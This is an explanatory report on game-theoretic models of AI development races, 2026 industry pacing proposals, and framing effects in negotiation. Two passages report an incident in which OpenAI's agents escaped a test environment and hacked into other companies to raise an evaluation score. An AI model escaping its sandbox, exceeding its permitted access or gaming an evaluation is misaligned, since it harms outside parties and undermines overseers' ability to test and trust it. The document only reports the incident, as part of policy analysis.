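A state must fear catastrophe far more to pause while its rival races. Pausing becomes the best reply only when C reaches about 8.86 if W = 1, or 5.91 if W = 0.7, because a state can't reduce the danger much alone. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if both race and still 12.3 percent if one pauses, since the racing state will probably win.

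These limits separate three of the four situations that Roussel and colleagues describe. With W = 1 and equal rivals, both states race if C is below 1.59. This situation, called Preemption, is a prisoner's dilemma for equal rivals because both would be better off if both paused. If C is between 1.59 and 8.86, the states are in Trust, an assurance game. If C is above 8.86, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

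Trust covers a wide range of cases, and in some of them a pause is precarious. At C = 2 and W = 1, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will too. If C rises to 5, 20 percent is enough. A smaller prize also lowers the threshold, which falls to 42 percent at C = 2 when W is reduced to 0.7.

### When one side is ahead

The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state has a substantial lead, which can make that state more careful and its rival more reckless. With a gap of 0.2, W = 1 and C = 2, the weaker state has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause. Its chance rises to 38 percent if it races while the leader pauses, which makes racing worth the risk. The leader foresees this and still pauses, because it will probably win anyway and would rather not cause the catastrophe itself.

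Not every laggard behaves this way. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a moderately hostile or less capable laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* turns the laggard's temptation into a game that people can play. Each round, safe development moves a player one step and unsafe development one and a half, and the player who gets furthest wins 100 units of experimental money. A player one step behind a safe rival can catch up by developing unsafely for two rounds. But the risk falls only on the player who takes it, so the game doesn't test how people respond to a danger to everyone.

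### When second place is worth nothing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not slow the race. His players decide when to deploy an AI whose value, V, changes over time. The first to deploy pays a cost I and becomes the leader. The AI is safe with probability π, in which case the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise, both lose D.

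The leader's payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deployment is worth more than zero to the leader only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which depends on D.

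Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100.

| Follower's share S | Leading beats following once V exceeds | Deploying beats zero once V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.25 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 41.7 |
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

When the leader and follower split the prize equally, leading never beats following, because only the leader bears the cost of deployment. As the follower's share (S) falls towards zero, players prefer leading to following at ever lower values of the prize (V). Below S = 0.4, this limit is lower than the value at which the leader can expect to break even, and Tan calls the gap between the two limits the "suicide region". In this region, each player would rather deploy at a loss than wait for the other to do it. If S is 0 and V is 25, for example, the leader can expect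 to lose 10 and the follower 20. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe widens the region. At S = 0, the upper limit rises from 37.5 to 62.5, while the lower one stays at 12.5.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can preserve the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In the AI race he describes, waiting offers no protection because the rival deploys instead.

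The argument depends on that assumption. If neither player deploys, neither loses anything. At V = 25 and S = 0, mutual waiting is worth 0, deploying alone −10 and being left behind −20. If both rush to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, each has an expected payoff of −15. Payoffs ranked this way make an assurance game. Tan has shown that a larger catastrophe won't stop a player who is sure its rival is about to deploy, but at this value of V, two players who trusted each other would wait.

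Their trust would be harder to maintain if both expected the AI to become more valuable. Once V passed 37.5, deployment would be worthwhile, and each would try to deploy first. Each would therefore want to deploy just before that point, then just before the other's new date, and so on, moving earlier towards the point where V is 12.5. A treaty would have to keep working as the prize grew. Tan's pessimism is easier to defend if, as he assumes, the race is already under way when his model begins.

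A larger D gives a player more reason to deploy first if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it puts the chance of being safe at 80 percent for its own AI and 70 percent for its rival's, then with the figures above and S = 0, it would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing to it, to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. A frightening accident could therefore speed up a race if each side concluded that only the other was careless.

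### Is the race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman, who call the assurance game a trust dilemma, argue that the dangers of racing follow from assumptions that supporters of a race already make. These supporters assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put survival first.

A state racing for a decisive advantage in AI would have to survive three dangers to win. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The AI's abilities would have to grow very fast for the advantage to be decisive, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Anyone who controlled an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies could also overpower their own country's institutions. If the state had an 80 percent chance of surviving each danger, it would have a 51 percent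 chance of surviving all three. Racing alone would then beat the status quo only if the state valued dominance at least about as much as it feared failure.

Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be sufficient, because a state in a trust dilemma needs only enough confidence in its rival, not certainty.

The risks of war and of losing control of the AI give a state more reason to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone than the risk to democracy does. The collapse of democratic checks would be a disaster for most Americans, but not necessarily for the few people who controlled the AI, and China's leaders already rule without such checks. A government would also have less to fear from racing alone if it thought it could hide its project or that its rival wouldn't dare attack. Whether the race is a trust dilemma therefore depends on how likely leaders think each danger is. Katzke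 and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, compares racing alone with mutual restraint. If neither state builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one builds it, that state either wins or loses control. Suppose losing control would be k times as bad as winning would be good. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint if the chance of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50 percent if k is 1 and 10 percent if k is 9.

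How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect this limit, since neither side loses if both abstain. It does affect how much each side must trust the other before abstaining. For example, suppose racing carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. If defeat is as bad as winning is good, a state should abstain when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will abstain too. If defeat is five times as bad, the state must be at least 71 percent sure.

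The winner's advantage plays a larger part for Roussel and colleagues because they use "pause" to mean a temporary halt rather than a lasting ban. In their model, one of the two states always builds superintelligence eventually, even after a mutual pause, so a state that pauses can still lose. A lasting ban would remove the prize. Two people could therefore agree on every risk and still disagree about whether a "pause" is stable because they have different agreements in mind.

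### Beliefs about costs and timelines

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries first choose whether to develop AGI carefully or accelerate. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is less.

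Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. The expected gain from accelerating is then a quarter of the difference between first and second, or 2. Even if the technology is the same, two governments that put the shared cost at 1 are in a prisoner's dilemma, while two that put it at 3 are in an assurance game.

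Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round, with each earning returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. They conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the ordinary returns then matter more. In the simplest version, where each country keeps one policy throughout, their inequality supports this conclusion only for governments that value the lead more than they fear the cost.

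With the figures above and a shared cost of 1, cooperation requires careful development to bring in at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in any round, but only 0.11 more if the chance is 10 percent. With a shared cost of 3, a higher chance of AGI instead makes cooperation easier to sustain. At a 50 percent chance, cooperation survives even if accelerating alone brings in up to 1 more per round than careful development, but at 10 percent the limit is 0.11. As AGI comes closer, a government that fears catastrophe has more reason to hold back, while one that mainly fears losing has less.

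Two countries can also agree to be careful, and to accelerate permanently if either one cheats. If AGI is distant enough, this threat can keep both careful even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that ordinary returns are higher when both are careful than when both accelerate. The threat works only if they can detect cheating.

Repeated play doesn't always encourage cooperation. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. He finds that repeated play, new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when he adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

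### What changes if the assumptions change?

Roussel and colleagues assume the 15 percent risk in their model, based partly on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But those figures describe the danger of advanced AI in general, while the 15 percent is meant to represent the extra danger of racing instead of pausing. The model also assumes that a pause is perfectly safe.

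The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be for an equal rival to answer a pause with a pause, for different amounts of risk added by racing. In the model, one number sets both the added risk and the speed a state gains by racing, so a smaller risk also means a smaller gain.

| Risk added by racing | Minimum C if W = 1 | Minimum C if W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.76 | 2.33 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 1.75 |
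| 15% | 1.59 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.11 |

The upper rows also show a problem with limiting states to two choices. A real government could stay in an agreement and cut corners slightly. If states could choose any safety level, a mutual pause would be stable only if C were at least 4 when W = 1, or at least 2.5 when W = 0.7. At C = 2 and W = 1, a state whose rival paused would not race all-out, but it would still cheat a little. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a third option, such as continuing with more safety work, might change their results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* lets companies vary their speed continuously over time.

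The minimum C also depends on luck (σ). Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the minimum from 1.59 to 0.76 for equal rivals with W = 1, because the extra speed then raises the chance of winning by less. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations somebody always wins, so σ measures only how unpredictable the winner is.

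A third or fourth competitor usually makes restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. It is also harder to trust that every company will keep an agreement when there are more of them. If each of five rivals has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own ability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

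Tan expects his result to hold with more players, since a catastrophe would still hit all of them equally. If the leader suffered more than the followers, the result would fail, because the catastrophe would no longer cancel out and fear of it would make players slower to go first.

### Two separate routes to restraint

Fear of catastrophe restrains a state only to the extent that its restraint makes catastrophe less likely. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, breaking a mutual pause raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 percent, so fear has a strong effect. When the rival is already racing, pausing lowers the chance by less than three percentage points, so fear has little effect. For Abraham and colleagues and for Tan, fear has no effect once the rival is racing, because the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

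A smaller prize encourages pausing even where a state cannot reduce the danger, because it makes going first less attractive. With equal rivals and a 15 percent risk, the minimum C for a stable mutual pause is 2.59W − 1. If W is below about 0.39, pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival even if a catastrophe would be no worse than getting nothing. However, the prize may have to shrink a lot. In the example from Tan's model, the follower needs 40 percent of the value to close the suicide region, or 44 percent if the catastrophe is twice as bad. Rivals would also have to make a promise to share the gains believable, which they may not be able to do.

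The difference matters most when the two sides disagree about the danger. Suppose one state puts C at 3 and its equal rival puts it at 1. If W = 1, the less worried state races whatever its rival does, and the more worried one races in response. Raising the more worried state's estimate of C changes nothing unless it exceeds 8.86. But if both believe that the loser would keep 30 percent of the value of a safe win, each prefers to pause if the other does. The more worried state would need to be 23 percent sure that its rival would pause, and the less worried one 85 percent sure.

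## When would competing AI companies slow down together?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about how the industry could slow down together. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require, because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

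Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents that pressure as a prisoner's dilemma, but the statement fits an assurance game just as well. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could stop a race in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

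A week before the statement came out, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to raise their score on an evaluation. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training and that the industry might have to pace development.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for pacing, which means that companies keep training models but slow capability development so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a more capable group of agents could have turned the OpenAI incident into a catastrophe. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

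His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon said they supported pacing.

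### How much slower, and by what measure?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law on 30 November that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

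In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, under the proposed law, would add at most 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. The actual delay could be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

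Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want companies to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing their safeguards are adequate. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text.

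Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures for perplexity and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that it is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If reinforcement learning makes a model better at research without making it much better at predicting text, companies could stay within the limit and still race.

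### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want to slow down for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also suspects a commercial motive. Others, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

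An agreement among leading AI companies could save them billions in training costs and make it harder for newcomers to overtake them. It could also break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Still, a slowdown that profits a company can also make everyone safer, and the design of the rule matters more than the company's motive for supporting it. A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first and let followers catch up, whereas expensive paperwork for every company would hurt small ones most.

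Amodei says a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top", but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei concedes that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully.

### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

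The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which covers research and society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g, below full speed.

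There is no risk while the more capable company stays at or below the safety threshold. Once it goes above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, can grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. During a pause, the existing AI remains dangerous until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a company's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β measures how much its rival's progress hurts it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so equal progress raises both companies' profits.

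As an illustration, suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.2 and safety advances at half of full speed. Companies discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and the hazard is constant whenever capability is above the threshold. If both companies race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year (0.4 − 0.2). If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow half as fast, at 10 percent. Racing together therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth a year but exposes them to the hazard.

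The general limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which come to 10 and 20 percent in this example.

| Hazard | What the companies do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Both race |
| 10–20% a year | Both race or both pace |
| Above 20% a year | Both pace; permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Below the lower limit, both companies prefer mutual racing, so they are in deadlock. Between the limits, they face something like an assurance game. At a hazard of 15 percent, pacing is worth five years of current profits to each company and racing is worth four, but neither can reach the better outcome by slowing down alone.

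The upper limit depends on what a company would do if it were ahead of a rival that always raced. If it slowed to the speed of safety, it would lose 20 percentage points of profit growth a year but avoid the hazard until the rival caught up. It would therefore be better off slowing down if the hazard were above 20 percent. The rival's speed does not affect this limit because the leader cannot change how fast the rival goes.

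A company that wrongly trusts its rival to slow down can lose little by it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The former leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

In the pacing equilibrium, a company that falls behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits. The leader gives up its lead, which is the opposite of what critics of incumbents fear. However, the model has only two companies, so it doesn't address whether they would shut out newcomers. Pacing fails if capability is already far above the threshold, because the leader would have to wait too long and waiting would itself be dangerous. Companies may therefore be unable to keep an agreement that they could have kept if they had made it earlier.

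Faster safety research helps because companies then give up less growth by pacing. If safety advanced at 75 percent of full speed, the two limits would fall to 5 and 10 percent. But if the hazard rises in proportion to capability's lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

### How rivalry affects the bargain

The equations mostly imply that pacing is easier when each company's progress hurts the other more. A higher β makes mutual racing less profitable, so pacing becomes better for both companies at a lower hazard. If β were almost as high as α, the commercial contest would be close to zero-sum. Equal progress would barely raise either company's profits, so even a small hazard would make mutual pacing better.

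The upper limit does not depend on β. The gap between the limits is (1 − g)β, so the range in which the outcome depends on trust widens as rivalry increases. When β is close to zero, that range almost disappears, and nearly every level of hazard leads only to racing or only to pacing.

Now suppose one company secretly breaks a pacing agreement when the hazard is 15 percent. Until its rival notices, it gains 20 points of profit growth a year and takes on 15 points of hazard, for a net gain of 5 points a year. This gain doesn't depend on β, because the rival keeps pacing either way. Once the rival starts to race in response, the rival's faster progress reduces the first company's net gain by 10 points a year, leaving it 5 points a year worse off than under mutual pacing.

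So β determines how much a company loses from retaliation, and α determines how much it gains by cheating. The table gives the value of each course of action in years of current profits, assuming a hazard of 15 percent.

| α | β | Both pace | Both race | Cheat and never be caught | Longest delay in detection that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 38 months |
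| 0.40 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 46 months |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 18 months |

A higher α makes pacing more valuable, but it makes racing even more valuable and cheating much more tempting. A higher β reduces all the payoffs, but it increases pacing's advantage over racing and makes the agreement easier to enforce.

These conditions assume that each company is certain of the other's strategy. A company that paced while its rival secretly raced would lose 10 points of profit growth a year with β at 0.2, or 15 points with β at 0.3, and would still be exposed to the hazard. A company that doubted its rival would therefore have more to lose from pacing if β were higher, even though the rival would have less reason to cheat.

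### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before a new capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to affect profits and risk. In the example, a company that cheats for a year gains half a unit of capability on its rival and keeps that lead after the rival finds out and speeds up.

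The longest lag at which pacing holds depends heavily on the hazard. With the original values of α and β, it is about 6 months at a hazard of 11 percent, 13 months at 12 percent and 38 months at 15 percent. At 20 percent or more, pacing holds at any lag, because a company no longer benefits from cheating even while undetected. Below 10 percent, no amount of openness helps, because both companies would rather race.

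A longer lag can therefore turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma without changing anyone's view of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal research could shorten the lag, which is an argument for the first step of Amodei's plan. The evaluators would have to tell rivals promptly when a company sped up, because the lag would remain if they reported only to the company they were evaluating.

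AI models may be dangerous before they are released. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. If internal models can cause a disaster, a hidden race is dangerous from the start, and a rival that discovers it at release may be too late to prevent the disaster.

### Separating the prize from the shared hazard

A company may race because it wants the prize, or because it ignores the harm its AI could do to others. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three frontier labs (companies that develop some of the most capable AI models) each choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

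The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but is far from guaranteeing it. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

Delay reduces the hazard because safety knowledge has more time to grow, so Gan asks how large a reduction would persuade a lab to accept one more month. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint value, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard is enough, because it makes up for receiving profits later. A racing lab would require a reduction of about 8.3 points. This includes an extra 0.5 points because the lab ignores the two thirds of the harm that would fall on its rivals,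 and another 7.5 because a month's delay would hurt its chance of winning the prize.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both motives. The 37-month figure comes from applying his arrival-date formula to the research share in that row.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
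| Each lab counts all the harm from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest for the prize before changing anything else eliminates 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If the labs first start counting all the harm from their research, removing the contest eliminates only 39 percent of the 69 points. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

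The order matters because each motive multiplies the other's effect. A lab that counts only a third of the harm needs only a third of the benefit to justify going faster, so the prize is much more dangerous than it would be if labs counted all the harm. It therefore makes little sense to ask which motive causes the race.

### How much do the numbers prove?

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest's large role follows partly from that choice, since something has to explain why the labs race so fast despite the danger.

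If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, an average of 44 percent. The labs' disregard for harm to each other is then the larger cause on average. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, can reproduce the assumed race.

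The 69-month takeoff also depends on computing power doubling every six months throughout. Computing power would grow about 2,900-fold in that time, so labs could complete the takeoff with a tiny share of it. Slowing down helps only if the labs learn about safety while they wait. If they learned nothing, even a common rule would not slow them. Under a rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

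Risk also rises with the number of competitors. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs and 81 percent with four. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the companies. Under Gan's common rule, the risk is the same with any number of labs, provided that total hazard at a given speed doesn't rise with their number. In that case, a rule that bound every lab could provide safety without keeping newcomers out.

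### If labs published everything

Gan finds, surprisingly, that open source could slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every lab published each capability finding immediately, no lab could get ahead, so none would race for the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each would bear its full share of the benefits and dangers of going faster.

Ordinary open-weight releases do not work this way. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and one that keeps its best methods private still has a reason to race. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. Gan also does not explain why a lab would start publishing if its rivals did not. His result shows that secrecy adds to the value of winning the race, but not that releasing one more open model would slow anyone down.

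### What can one company or a voluntary pledge achieve?

Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run are examples of a company slowing down alone. Gan tests a much more extreme case, in which one of the three labs cuts the share of its computing power used for research to 0.06 percent, while its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring.

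Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But the labs in his model choose one level of research and keep it for the whole takeoff, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish a rival, so they can sometimes sustain pacing without a government if they notice a breach soon enough.

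### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence tests how far a voluntary agreement can go. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Silva (2026), in *Superintelligence Accord*, describes it as a one-page pledge. It asks each company for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
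- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) critically summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026), but it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI.

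The accord's defenders think cooperation will achieve more than compulsion. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei says the accord recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had adopted alone. The text also leaves open the possibility that its four layers could later become law.

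Better safety work could reduce the danger even if nobody slowed down. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. But the labs also respond to the lower risk by raising the share they put into capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent. The accord does not require labs to devote any particular share to safety, and Gan's model can't be used to judge how well the accord's audits would work.

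The auditors could also make pacing easier by revealing a company's internal progress to its rivals. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so a company could pass every check and still hide how far ahead it was. Sharing that information at the regular meetings might help, although talks among the largest competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Putting the four layers into law would make them compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

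## Does the way people see a contest change how they act in it?

Models of AI races specify the payoffs and predict what rational players would do. Real players also have beliefs about what kind of contest they are in, and those beliefs may be wrong. Experimenters can isolate the effect of these beliefs by keeping the payoffs the same and changing only how people see the contest.

### One game with two names

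In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American college students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which they called the Community Game for some students and the Wall Street Game for others. The rules and payoffs were identical, but in the first round about two thirds of the students cooperated in the Community Game, compared with about one third in the Wall Street Game.

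People who knew the players had predicted how each would behave, but a reputation for cooperation did not indicate how a player would act. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots whose instructors made the predictions, had a similar result. In both experiments, the game's name affected the players' behavior far more than the predictors had expected.

Defecting pays more in any single round whatever the other player does, so the name should have made little difference if players cared only about their own winnings. But many people would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates. For them the game is an assurance game, and they have to guess what the other player will do. With the assurance-game payoffs used earlier, cooperating is the better choice if the other player has a two-thirds chance of cooperating, but not if the chance is one third. A name that changes what players expect of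 each other can therefore change what they do, even if it doesn't change what they want.

Later experiments mostly support this explanation. *Investigating Dishonesty* reviews earlier work and reports that the effect of the name disappears when the players move one after the other. The second player can then see what the first has done and no longer needs a hint. The name also had no effect in one study of dictator games, in which one person divides some money and the other has no choice. Another study did change dictators' behaviour by describing the division as a tax, which led their political loyalties to influence their decisions.

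The same name can also have the opposite effect. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players taking turns in a repeated game contributed more when it was called the Wall Street Game. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reported mixed results from games in which people contribute to a common fund. Players' beliefs about others predicted their contributions, but so did how much they generally cared about other people's gains.

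The names given to the choices in a game can also affect how people play. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* found that giving the choices moral labels made players more willing to cooperate and to pay to punish each other. Calling AI development a race could therefore make rivals expect the worst of each other, but the effect depends on what the word leads them to expect, and some may think of a sporting contest with rules.

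### The mistake of the fixed pie

Negotiators often assume that the other side wants the opposite of what they want on every issue. Psychologists call this zero-sum belief about bargaining the fixed-pie assumption. The American congressman Floyd Spence applied it to arms control when he reasoned that the Soviet Union would accept a treaty only if it served Soviet interests, and that such a treaty could not serve America's.

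Suppose two AI companies are negotiating over inspections and over how long to wait between models. One company values getting its way on inspections at 8 points and getting its way on the wait at 2. The other company's values are reversed. Each gets 5 points if they split the difference on both issues, but 8 if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. A negotiator who assumes the other company has the same priorities will see no reason to propose that trade.

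In *Social Perception in Negotiation* (1990), Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie asked negotiators at several points what they thought the other side wanted. Most wrongly assumed at first that the other side's interests were directly opposed to their own, and some never noticed issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. Negotiators who corrected their mistake early, often within the first few minutes, tended to earn more. They may have been better negotiators, so this alone does not prove that correcting the mistake raised their earnings.

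Experiments that changed what negotiators knew provide better evidence. Thompson and Terri DeHarpport (1994) showed some negotiators the other side's payoffs after a practice round. These negotiators judged the other side's interests more accurately in later rounds and reached better agreements than those who received less feedback. Carsten De Dreu, Sander Koole and Wolfgang Steinel (2000) told some negotiators that they would have to explain how they made their decisions. This weakened the fixed-pie assumption and led to better agreements for both sides.

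Rival governments would find the first remedy harder to use. In the laboratory, an experimenter can show each side the other's true payoffs, but a government has to rely on what its rival says, and the rival may exaggerate how much a concession would hurt it in order to get more in return. Accountability is easier to arrange, because a legislature can ask its own negotiators how they know what the other side wants. Neither remedy would help in a contest that really was zero-sum.

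### How researchers measure zero-sum thinking

Some people see most of life as zero-sum. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, measured this outlook in about 20,400 Americans between October 2020 and July 2023. They asked people how strongly they agreed with four statements:

- if one ethnic group becomes richer, other groups generally pay for it;
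- if people without American citizenship do better economically, citizens generally pay for it;
- if one country makes more money from trade, the other makes less;
- if one income class becomes wealthier, others usually pay for it.

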